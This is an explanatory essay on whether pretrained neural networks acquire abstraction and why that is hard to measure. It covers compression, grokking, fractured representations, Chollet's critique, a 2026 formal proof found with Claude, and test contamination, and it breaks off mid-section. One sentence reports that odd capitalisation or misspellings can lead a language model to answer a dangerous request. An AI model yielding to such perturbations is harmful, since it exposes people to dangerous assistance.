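# Abstraction from large-scale pretraining: whether neural networks learn it and how it is measured

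## What abstraction and large-scale pretraining mean

In artificial intelligence, abstraction is the capacity to see what different cases have in common, form a concept or rule from it, and apply that rule to cases unlike the ones it was learned from. Large-scale pretraining means training a neural network that has little built-in knowledge to predict missing or upcoming pieces of a very large and varied body of data, such as text from the web. All of today's large language models begin this way. Some researchers hold that this training gives the networks abstract structure that nobody designed into them, while others think the networks have mostly picked up regularities that resemble it. This dispute grows out of an older one about whether a plain neural network can follow a rule at all.

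### Abstraction

The definition above follows *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a paper by Shanahan and Mitchell about agents that learn by trial and error. Shanahan and Mitchell use "abstraction" for a cluster of mental operations. The first is seeing a similarity, which means noticing that two things are alike in certain respects and concluding that they are alike in others. The next is forming a concept from the similarities among a set of things, so that each of them is an instance of it. Applying the concept means recognising something new as an instance and inferring an unobserved fact about it.

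In their example, five-year-old Josie goes to nursery by car with her mother on weekdays and walks up the hill to the supermarket with her father at weekends. From such episodes she has formed the concept of a journey, which has a starting point, movement along a path, some obstacles and a destination. The concept includes the types of event and their order, but leaves out the colour of the car and the people in the street. When Josie later plays a computer game in which she must fetch a magic ring from a distant castle, she knows to look for a means of transport, and tries the unicorn.

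Shanahan and Mitchell require that a concept apply over a wider domain than the one in which the learner acquired it. They call the distance between the two domains the transfer gap. For example, someone who learned a concept from trips might apply it to a unicorn, though none of those trips involved one. Much of what machine learning counts as generalisation involves hardly any gap, because the test cases come from the same statistical distribution as the training cases. Shanahan and Mitchell consider an analogy-solving network close to the opposite of abstraction if it scores well on new puzzles of the kind it trained on but is useless for anything else.

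In a study discussed by Shanahan and Mitchell, Voudouris and colleagues tested children aged six to ten and AI agents from a 2019 competition in the same virtual arena, where a reward sat on a pillar too high to reach. The solution was to push a tall box into the pillar and knock the reward off. The children had watched a two-minute video and played some tutorial levels, none of which had an object on a pillar. Forty-two percent of the children solved the task (60% of the ten-year-olds), and none of the agents did. However, the children also had years of practice pushing and poking things in the real world, while the agents' experience was limited to a small virtual one, so the result does not settle whether the agents lacked a capacity for abstraction or the experience to abstract from.

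The word "abstraction" covers several abilities, and a system can have one without the others. It may *hold* an abstract representation, meaning that its internal activity shares some feature whenever a journey is under way, whether by car or on foot. It may *form* a new abstraction from a handful of cases. Or it may *use* an abstraction in an unfamiliar setting, as Josie does with the castle. A network that has extracted the notion of a plural noun from billions of sentences holds an abstraction, but we can infer little from this about whether it could form a new one from three examples. Another network might work out a rule from three examples but fail to apply it when the symbols are unfamiliar.

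Abstraction in the sense used here is different from the use of abstract words. "Freedom" is an abstract word because it names nothing one can see or touch, but a system can place it correctly in a sentence by knowing which words usually surround it. Following the instruction "Put the smaller object on the left" with unfamiliar objects requires abstraction, even though the instruction contains only concrete words.

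### Rules, surface patterns and shortcuts

Suppose a model has seen one example, in which the string "ab" becomes "AB". It may have learned to capitalise each letter, or only that "ab" goes with "AB". The example can't show which, because both would reproduce it. A new string such as "cd" can distinguish them, because the rule gives "CD" while the stored pair gives no answer. The stored pair is a surface pattern, meaning a regularity that is tied to particular symbols, words or formats and stops helping when these change.

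More examples rule out some possibilities but don't remove the problem. If the test items are "usa" and "uk", a model could answer correctly because it has seen "USA" and "UK" thousands of times. Such a surface pattern is called a shortcut because it lets the model answer correctly without the rule the test was meant to require. A better item would be "qzv", since nobody writes "QZV". If the model has seen each of those letters capitalised in other strings, getting "qzv" right is also a small case of compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of parts that all appeared in training. Capitalising Greek letters after practice on English ones would require generalising further.

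Rules also take less storage. There are 18,278 strings of one to three English letters, and a learner that stores pairs needs an entry for each. A learner with the rule needs only 26 pairings and the instruction to use them at every position, and can then handle strings of any length. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) say the field generally assumes that abstract structure is simpler than a description of the statistics it produces, and that a learner who infers the structure generalises more reliably. They add that the structure and the statistics are hard to tell apart from outside, because the structure produces the statistics.

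The data alone does not determine the rule either. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a learner who is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. One learner offers "3,4 -> 5", thinking of the number line. Another offers "3,4 -> 3", assuming that a string sharing characters with the example is more likely to be valid. Neither has made a mistake. They differ in their inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Much of the argument about pretraining concerns whether it gives a network an inductive bias that favours rules.

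The letter example is convenient because we wrote the rule and so know what it is. Researchers call this a synthetic task. With natural text, we may not know the rule.

### How the networks learn

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by their weights and adds the results, and its activation depends on the sum. Training adjusts the weights step by step so that the network's output moves closer to the desired one.

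For most language models the desired output is the next token, a token being a word, part of a word or another symbol. Hallin (2025), in *Foundation models for high-energy physics*, writes the quantity that the model learns as

p(x_i | x_{i−1}, …, x_0),

the probability of token x_i given all the tokens before it. Training penalises the model by −log p for the token that really came next. After "The sandwich contains peanut", a model that gave "butter" a probability of 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 0.1; one that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. Some models fill gaps instead and learn to complete "I like ___ sprouts". Either way the text supplies its own answers and no human has to label anything, which is why researchers speak of self-supervision.

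Most such models are transformers. A transformer processes a sequence through many layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets every position draw information from other positions, in proportions that depend on the input. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), illustrates this with a sentence that begins "She ate the ice-cream with the". The network can link the next word to the eating if it is "spoon", or to the ice-cream if it is "strawberries". The design contains no grammar, list of concepts or store of rules. The report describes this as an advantage because architectures with few built-in assumptions, though slower to learn, can absorb more data and suit more kinds of it.

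Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, usually on the prediction task just described. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that set off much of this debate in 2020, has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to Hallin. By 2025, training on trillions of tokens had become routine. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the pretrained network further on a narrower task. In in-context learning, the user instead puts a few examples into the prompt, such as "ab" with "AB" and "cd" with "CD", and the model continues the pattern for "ef" without any change to its weights. Developers now often produce what are called reasoning models by adding a stage of reinforcement learning, in which rewards for good answers teach the model to write out long reasoning before it replies.

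All of this also applies outside language. Hallin describes a small transformer, OmniJet-α, that learned to predict the next token in sequences encoding jets, the sprays of particles from a collider. Researchers then had it classify jets, and it did better than the same kind of model starting from random weights, especially when classification data were scarce. Comparing a pretrained network with a randomly initialised one is the basic way to find out what pretraining contributes. Here pretraining helped with a different task, but one in the same domain and therefore fairly close to the original.

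### The claim of 2021

Bommasani and colleagues introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision at scale, that can be adapted to a wide range of further tasks. Large language models are the best-known examples, but the term also covers models of images, code, proteins and speech. In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang (2021) explain that they decided against "pretrained model" because it suggested that everything of interest happened after pretraining. They chose "foundation" to convey something unfinished that others build on.

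The term "foundation model" is still loosely defined. The Stanford report's chapter on understanding says that it has no precise technical definition and treats self-supervision as the one feature all such models share. Four years later, Hallin still starts from the Stanford wording but drops the self-supervision requirement and instead requires that using the pretrained representation improve performance on the new task.

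Bommasani and colleagues' report centres on emergence, which it defines as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". It describes the history of the field as a series of steps towards more emergence. With machine learning, systems learned how to perform a task from examples, so programmers no longer had to specify the procedure. With deep learning, systems also learned the features used for prediction, which experts had previously designed by hand. With foundation models, whole functions began to emerge. The report's main example is in-context learning, which GPT-3 could do even though OpenAI had neither specifically trained it to do so nor expected it.

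So far this claim is about general usefulness, which a model could achieve by storing many surface patterns. The report comes closest to abstraction in its chapter on reasoning. Planning a chemical synthesis and proving a theorem in propositional logic look nothing alike, but both consist of building a tree from the target down to available ingredients or axioms, respectively. Bommasani and colleagues believed that a model trained across many domains could learn the shared structure of the search once, and that adaptation would then only have to supply each task's vocabulary. That is abstraction in Shanahan and Mitchell's sense, across a wide gap between tasks. In 2021 it was a hope supported by some early results on transfer, and the argument for it rests largely on what a model must learn to predict varied data.

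Other parts of the same report are more reserved. The language chapter finds that foundation models often fail to acquire the systematic abstractions expected of people. For example, a model that uses a grammatical construction correctly once may not do so again, especially when the subject matter changes. The reasoning chapter calls high-level reasoning a core challenge and observes that models of the time were trained to predict the next low-level step, without being trained to plan first. Reasoning models have since made that remark out of date, at least as a description of how developers train. Bommasani and Liang compared foundation models to the fast, automatic and "surface-level" half of human thinking, which slower analytic methods might complement.

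How to measure any of this was also an open question. A foundation model normally needs some adaptation before it can do a task, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that a good score may be due to the model or to clever adaptation. They call for measuring a model's own properties directly, but say it is unclear how to do so. The difficulty has grown with reasoning models and with the harness, the software that supplies a model with inputs, memory and tools during a test.

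Its discussion of understanding raises a further question that carries over to abstraction. If understanding consists in using language the right way, behavioural tests are the right tests, however hard it is to agree on them. If it consists in having the right internal structure, they can only ever be indirect evidence, and researchers must also look inside the network. One common instrument is a probe, a small model trained to read a property off the network's internal activity. (*Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?* (2023) applies the word more broadly, to any specially designed setting that tests for a capability.)

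### Why symbols seemed necessary

Many cognitive scientists thought the claim was wrong in principle. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system is systematic by construction because it has a slot for the chaser and a slot for the chased, and anything of the right type can fill either. Similarly, a program that capitalises text has a variable that stands for any letter, so it handles "qzv" as easily as "ab". The neural networks of the time had no such variables, and Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that these networks could not be models of the mind.

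Experiments supported the objection. Griffiths and colleagues, who on the whole side with the networks, acknowledge that newer architectures did not solve the problem on their own, since networks trained from scratch on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalise systematically. *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?* reviews earlier studies which found that general-purpose networks, including transformers, could not learn a full grammar from biased observations, and which concluded that symbolic mechanisms were important. Kumar and colleagues likewise recall that researchers often got networks to perform abstract tasks only by building the structure of the task into them. In 2022 Shanahan and Mitchell still considered variables that can bind to anything to be the missing piece, though they allowed that perhaps a large enough body of human language might lead a large enough transformer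 to find a general-purpose mechanism for completing patterns.

By 2025 Griffiths and colleagues thought that a pretrained network can have quite different inductive biases from one trained from scratch, including biases towards rule-like behaviour, so the older failures are weaker evidence about pretrained models than they seem. They judge networks by the standards we apply to people, who also reason worse when a conclusion clashes with what they know about the world. But they also list shortcomings. Odd capitalisation or a misspelling can still lead a language model to answer a dangerous request that it should decline. Models also need more data than people, who learn from an estimated 10 to 100 million words, and models trained on that amount are less impressive. The need for more data is more relevant to how models form abstractions than to whether they have them.

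Griffiths and colleagues stress that language and computer code are products of symbolic systems. A network without built-in symbols has therefore still learned from data full of their traces. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a wide range of trained networks contain symbolic structure that ties each item to its role. The match between the networks and a symbol system is approximate, so the paper rejects both the view that networks make symbols superfluous and the view that they simply implement a symbol system. If that is right, a network might capitalise nearly any string without containing anything quite like a programmer's variable.

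## The argument that broad pretraining produces abstraction

The Stanford report of 2021 hoped that a model trained across many domains would learn the structure they share, but why should predicting text have that effect? The reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Predicting broad data well amounts to compressing it.
2. When there is a lot of data and the model's capacity is limited, shared rules are the cheapest way to compress it.
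3. Gradient training, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that reduces prediction error, finds those rules in a plain architecture and not some other good predictor.
4. The rules it finds also work outside the training data.

The link between prediction and compression is an undisputed mathematical result. Whether compression favors rules depends on how one counts the bits needed to describe the model. Most of the disagreement is about what networks learn in training and how widely it generalizes.

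### Prediction as compression

Lossless compression encodes data in fewer bits so that a receiver can restore it exactly. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the best code gives short codewords to likely symbols and long ones to unlikely symbols. If a model assigns the next symbol a probability p, the ideal code length is −log₂ p bits. For one of 26 equally likely letters, that is 4.7 bits. This length is the same quantity as a language model's training loss, in a different unit.

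Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, explain how a technique called arithmetic coding reaches this ideal almost exactly. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols, in proportion to the model's probabilities. In their example the text begins with "AI". The model gives "A" a probability of 0.45, so the sender keeps the part from 0 to 0.45 and divides that again. "I" has a probability of 0.6 after "A", which leaves the part from 0.09 to 0.36. Its width is 0.27, or 0.45 × 0.6. By the end of the text the width equals the product of all the probabilities, and the sender transmits a binary number that lies inside the interval. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions and recovers the text. The number of bits is, to within a bit or two,

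L = −log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Since training minimises this same sum, a model with a lower loss on some text also compresses that text into fewer bits.

The equivalence between prediction and compression does not by itself show whether a model has learned rules. Any compressor can also be used as a predictor, and Delétang and colleagues used the file compressor gzip to generate images, though very noisy ones. Gzip works largely by finding repeated strings, which are surface patterns.

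Delétang and colleagues' main experiment is more suggestive. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mostly on text, to compress images and recorded speech in pieces of 2,048 bytes. In their table of results, it reduced image patches to 48% of their original size and speech to 21% (the paper's summary gives somewhat better figures). The image format PNG reduced the images to 58.5%, and the audio format FLAC reduced the speech to 30.3%. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia made the image files larger, in one case more than doubling them. So the large model could pick up regularities in material very unlike its training data. However, it differed from the small ones in size as well as in breadth of training, and a model can save many bits on a photograph just by using the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

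### When a rule is cheaper than a list

The figures above leave out the cost of the model. A receiver needs the model too, and at two bytes per weight Chinchilla takes up 140 GB, which is absurd for compressing a single gigabyte. The full cost has two parts:

total = bits for the model + bits for the data, given the model.

When both parts count towards the total, a rule can take far fewer bits than a list of answers. For example, there are 26 × 26 = 676 two-letter strings to capitalise. A learner that stores every answer separately has to record which of 676 possible outputs belongs to each input. Each entry takes log₂ 676, or about 9.4 bits, so the whole list takes roughly 6,350 bits. A learner that works letter by letter needs 26 entries of 4.7 bits, or about 122 bits, plus a statement that the same mapping applies at every position. Even if that statement takes another hundred bits, the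 total is less than a twentieth of the length of the list.

The gap widens quickly as the strings get longer. For strings of length n the list takes n × 26ⁿ × 4.7 bits, while the letter map stays the same size:

| Length of string | Number of strings | Bits to store every answer | Bits for the letter map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 676 | 6,350 | 122 |
| 3 | 17,576 | 248,000 | 122 |
| 4 | 456,976 | 8.6 million | 122 |
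| 5 | 11,881,376 | 279 million | 122 |

But a learner only has to account for the examples it has seen. Thirteen two-letter strings contain 26 letters, so listing their answers takes 122 bits, the same as the complete letter map, and the rule itself must also be stated. With a dozen examples, memorising therefore takes fewer bits than learning the rule, which is why the premise requires a lot of data. Delétang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in transformers trained on Wikipedia. For each amount of data to compress, there was a best model size, beyond which additional weights took more bits to store than they removed from the compressed data. This size grew with the amount of data.

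Real data also have exceptions. Suppose that ten of the 676 strings have irregular capitals. Listing each exception takes 9.4 bits to identify the string and 9.4 bits to give the answer, so ten of them add 188 bits, and the rule with its exceptions is still far shorter than the full list. We should therefore expect a good compressor of natural text to contain both rules and memorized individual cases.

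There is an ideal version of this argument. Ray Solomonoff's predictor, from the 1960s, mixes the forecasts of all possible programs and gives a program q of length ℓ(q) bits the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)). For any data x it satisfies

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q),

where S(x) is the probability the mixture gives the data. In words, it does at most ℓ(q) bits worse than any program q, however long the data go on. If a short rule generates the data, the price of not knowing the rule in advance is small and fixed. But this predictor favours short programs by construction, and no computer can run it in full.

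An ordinary network has no such preference built in. Its training loss measures the bits needed to encode the data but not the bits needed to describe the model, so only the size of the network limits how much it can store in its weights. That limit may not be very tight. At two bytes each, GPT-3's weights take up 350 GB and its training tokens 600 GB, so it had room to store a good part of its training text token by token, but not all of it.

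One reply is to count the compressed size differently. The sender can transmit the training program instead of the weights, and the receiver can train the same network as the data arrives, predicting each new piece before learning from it. Delétang and colleagues note that very large networks compress much better under this count. The procedure also resembles pretraining on text that seldom repeats. A stored string helps predict later text only if it recurs, whereas a rule helps at once, so a network that learns the rule early avoids errors on the text that follows. I find this the better defence of the premise because it does not depend on the network being small. However, it supports only the claim that networks learn some regularity that continues to hold in the same stream of data, and many surface patterns also continue to hold.

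### What training finds: modular addition

Modular addition works like a clock, where the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 = 37. Researchers have used it to watch a network shift from memorising answers to applying a rule, because the rule is known and the table of all sums is small.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of such tables and tested them on the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the networks could not use its digits. In one run, a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 answered nearly all the training items correctly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of learning on the withheld items until about 100,000 steps, and approached a perfect score on them only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues named this late generalisation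 grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113, and found that it turns addition into rotation. For a given whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network then computes a + b as follows:

1. It represents each number as a point on a circle, a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
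2. It combines the two rotations with the identities taught in school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, it turns back by c to get cos(w(a+b−c)). This has its largest value, 1, when c is the correct sum.
4. It does this for several values of k at once, adds up the results, and gives the candidate with the highest total.

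The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single value would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. For any k, some wrong answer lies one step away from the right one on the circle and scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. That closest wrong answer is different for different values of k, so the sum separates the right answer from all the others much more clearly.

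The evidence for this account is unusually good. A weighted sum of these five waves explains 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues found that the loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five and fell by 70% when they removed everything else, so the part outside the algorithm was mostly noise.

They could also follow the algorithm as it formed. For the first 1,400 passes through the training set, the network memorised answers and did not use the five frequencies. The trigonometric mechanism grew between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, although the loss on withheld sums hardly changed. From then until about 14,000 passes, the network lost the memorised answers, and its performance on new sums suddenly improved, after the rule was already in place.

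Weight decay, a common training technique that keeps shrinking all weights towards zero, removed the memorised answers. Once the mechanism was complete, it needed smaller weights than the memorised answers did. Weight decay thus acts as a rough penalty on the model's complexity, which the ordinary loss leaves out. In Nanda and colleagues' set-up, the network never generalised without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions). Power and colleagues' million-step run did generalise without weight decay, but elsewhere they found that weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most other methods. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also observed grokking in linear regression and other simple models, and suggest that it may occur wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution.

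So gradient training can find a rule that nobody built in, which is more than many critics of neural networks expected, but it does not always do so. Power and colleagues also tried x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and the network only memorised the training examples, even with 95% of the table and 100,000 steps. A rule that is short in algebra may still be hard for a transformer to learn. The delay before generalisation seems inessential, since Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) could remove it from algorithmic tasks and induce it on images, language and molecules.

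Two differences from pretraining limit what one can conclude. The network had to learn only one rule and trained on the same 3,830 sums thousands of times, whereas a language model must learn a vast number of regularities at once. The test also required little transfer, since every withheld sum was a new pair of familiar numbers, and a 114th symbol would have no place on the circle.

### Correct outputs from disordered internals

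Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, doubt that training usually produces representations as tidy as those learned for modular addition. They propose that networks tend to develop a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the foliage behind it.

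The central experiment by Kumar, Clune and colleagues compares two networks that draw the same skull. The first comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. A small network drew each picture by converting each pixel's coordinates into a colour, and the network changed over generations through random mutations and visitors' choices. To make the second, the researchers gave the skull network's architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel, which produced a picture that looks identical to the first.

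The two networks are very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and changing certain single weights opens the mouth or closes an eye while the picture remains a skull. In the trained network, the two halves match only in the final layer, after twelve layers of irregular patches, so the network produces a symmetric picture without using symmetry. Changing a weight in it just distorts the image. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that two representations can agree on everything one observes and still respond differently to an intervention.

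The bred network turned out better because its ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later features could build on that symmetry. An earlier study ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with the finished pictures as fixed targets instead of letting visitors choose, and the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals. Optimizing toward a fixed target may therefore matter more than using gradients. Kumar, Clune and colleagues think language models face a similar problem because they are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. A model that needs some arithmetic for calculus before it has learned general arithmetic may develop a separate makeshift version.

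They also challenge the claim that compression produces useful rules. The shortest description of one skull doesn't need a separate control for the jaw, because the jaw never moves in the data, but that control would be useful for drawing another skull.

The skull is weak evidence about broad pretraining, though, because the network learned only one picture and the training set covered every pixel, so a patchwork could earn a perfect score. The authors wonder whether training on many skulls, or even trillions, would produce a unified representation, but they did not run that experiment. Their evidence on language models comes mostly from behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but wrongly gave ten as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. They infer that it used different procedures for the two questions, but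 it could equally have had one procedure for adding and misread the second question.

GPT-4 got such sums right. Kumar, Clune and colleagues reply that more training may have hidden the fracture without repairing it, and the skull example shows that this is possible. If so, correct answers on familiar material cannot count for or against the hypothesis. The hypothesis can be tested where examples are sparse, because they expect fractured models to handle novel material poorly, especially at the frontiers of knowledge.

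### Skill bought with data

A separate objection is that even when a network performs well, its performance may not be evidence of abstraction. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can produce skill at a task with enough training data, and that this skill need not come with any generality.

Chollet illustrates this with a lookup table. It stores situations and the right action for each, and handles a new situation by finding the most similar stored one. Given unlimited data, such a table could master any video game. Adding entries makes it more skilful but doesn't change its measure of similarity, which determines how far a new situation can differ from a stored one. Chollet believed that the deep learning systems of 2019 were much like this table. OpenAI Five trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the game Dota 2 and beat top professionals, but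 it could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

The objection applies especially to broad pretraining, which is the largest attempt so far to gain skill through more training data. If a model has been trained on much of the web, most test questions will resemble something in its training data, so a high score could equally come from learning a rule or from retrieving similar examples. Chollet allowed that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalise more strongly. But skill alone would not show this, and Chollet proposed a formal measure that accounts for built-in knowledge, experience and task difficulty.

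The argument shows that skill is poor evidence of generality, but pretrained networks may still be general. Success on a problem that neither the system nor its developers had met before, which Chollet calls developer-aware generalisation, would be better evidence. A famous unsolved problem in mathematics comes close, since there is no solution to look up.

### The proofs of 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and the method also proves a more general version of the hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s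 most famous problem*, that is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used two independent tools to compare the theorem with the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis, and ran the exported proof through several separately written checkers. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compile and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

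Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how the proof came about. Mathematicians had long ago proved a counterpart of the hypothesis for function fields. One of those proofs, due to Stepanov, uses multiplicity, which is roughly the number of times a root repeats. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to an analogous situation in the integers. Claude then suggested, among many other steps, how long a chain of constructions known as theta lifts would have to be to replace multiplicity.

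This looks very much like abstraction across a wide gap, because two areas share a structure and an argument from one works in the other once something fills the missing role. It rules out the simplest form of Chollet's worry, since no stored case contained the proof. It also counts against the expectation that models will be clumsy at the frontier of knowledge, at least in mathematics. However, some of the credit for seeing the similarity belongs to Alpöge, who chose the setting and the analogy, though by the same account Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof also doesn't show how efficiently the system learns, which is what Chollet most wanted to know. Developers can give a system almost unlimited practice in formal mathematics, because a checker can grade every attempt.

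The larger difficulty for the four-premise argument is that the proof does not isolate the effect of pretraining. Such systems also undergo reinforcement learning after pretraining, and rewards for correct solutions may teach a model strategies that it would never learn from prediction alone. They also search, trying many routes and discarding those that fail, so the finished proof is the best of many attempts and weak evidence of what a typical attempt looks like. Separating these contributions would require comparing networks that had different pretraining but the same reinforcement learning and search.

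Chess shows that the other ingredients can be enough. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and searching ahead, without any human games. Nanda and colleagues cite a finding that it still acquired many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 steps of training. Learning to prove theorems from scratch is harder. A program can learn from the result of every chess game, but a network with random weights would almost never write a valid proof of anything interesting, so it would get almost no reward. Pretraining probably gave Claude the language of mathematics and enough skill to begin. The proof does not show whether pretraining also supplied the ability to carry an argument from function fields to the integers, or whether that came later.

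## Why the amount of abstraction is hard to measure

Nobody has a measure of how much abstraction a network has, so researchers can't compare the amount before and after each stage of training to see which stage raised it. The training data are mostly unknown, many rules fit any given set of answers, and several stages of training could explain a success. A failure may be due to the format of the test, and different abstractions have no common unit for adding them together.

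### Unknown training data

Computing Shanahan and Mitchell's transfer gap requires knowing what the learner saw while acquiring a concept, and outsiders don't know this for most leading models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, graded 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. The companies were especially secretive about training data, and none adequately disclosed how much of it overlaps with the tests.

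Even when a model's training data are published, it is hard to find everything in them that duplicates a test item. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model with open data, for problems that match a test item in content but not in wording. For example, one test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function for the same job. They found such duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. The search took two days on eight H100 processors, although it covered only 1% of the pretraining data, along with all the data from later stages. Together, the standard filters they tried would have removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates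 and under 1% of the MBPP duplicates.

A large company could afford to search all of a model's training data, but the search wouldn't measure how far a test problem is from that data. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model judge whether two problems were the same, but somebody would still have to decide how far apart two problems are when they are related but not the same. Items that a model has never seen can also be very close to its training data. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in a reasoning test, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the other half. Accuracy did not rise on a related test of detective puzzles, but that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 did little better than guessing on the puzzles before fine-tuning.

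### Many rules fit the same answers

Douglas Hofstadter devised a family of letter-string puzzles. For example, if "abc" changes to "abd", how should "ijk" change? At least four rules fit the change from "abc" to "abd".

| Rule | mnc | ijk | xyz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance the last letter | mnd | ijl | none, as z has no successor |
| Make the last letter d | mnd | ijd | xyd |
| Turn every c into d | mnd | ijk | xyz |
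| Replace the whole string with abd | abd | abd | abd |

Most people answer "ijl". Hofstadter and Gabora (1989) write in *Synopsis of the workshop on humor and cognition* that few even think of "ijd" and virtually nobody suggests "abd". They attribute this agreement to people's common evolutionary history and similar experience. In other words, people share an inductive bias, since the example itself favours none of the four rules. The tester marks a network wrong for answering "ijd", even though it has found a rule that works for any string. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that in an earlier comparison of GPT-3 with people, the researchers used their own intuitions to decide which answers were correct.

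Well-chosen test strings narrow down which rule a network is using. "mnc" can't separate the first three rules in the table, while "ijk" separates all four. But a network that answers "ijl" might be advancing the last letter only in strings of fewer than ten letters. For any finite set of tests, there are rules that give the same answers on all of them but different answers on other strings.

The same problem affects the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), Chollet's collection of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a puzzle whose grids all have three rows and three columns. Each row contains one grey cell, whose position determines the colour of the row. Two researchers separately wrote programs to generate more examples. One program makes only three-column grids, while the other makes wider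 grids and divides each row into three regions. Both are consistent with the original examples, so a solver could have a rule that works on the narrow grids and still fail on the wide ones.

### Where success and failure come from

Even when a model clearly applies the intended rule, pretraining may not be the reason. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The developers have since corrected this. Someone who saw only the final score could easily have attributed it to a reasoning ability learned in pretraining. Long written reasoning and the harness also make it harder to tell what produced a result. If a model solves a letter puzzle by writing and running a short program, the result depends on both the model and the tool. Separating these contributions requires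 changing one while keeping the rest fixed, and for the largest models, only the developers can vary the training stages this way.

Failing a test is as ambiguous as passing one. Kumar and colleagues asked people to uncover the red tiles on a seven-by-seven board, one click at a time, while avoiding the blue ones. Some boards followed a rule of symmetry, and others had similar statistics without following it. The participants did no better on the symmetric boards. Adults clearly have a concept of symmetry, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that it was hard to recognise in this format. A network that fails a test may likewise have the rule but not recognise that it applies, or may make a mistake while applying it. Chance also affects the results. When Beger and colleagues required models to use each puzzle's rule in five different ways, GPT-5.4 passed 185 of 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in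 another, but only 146 in both.

### No common unit

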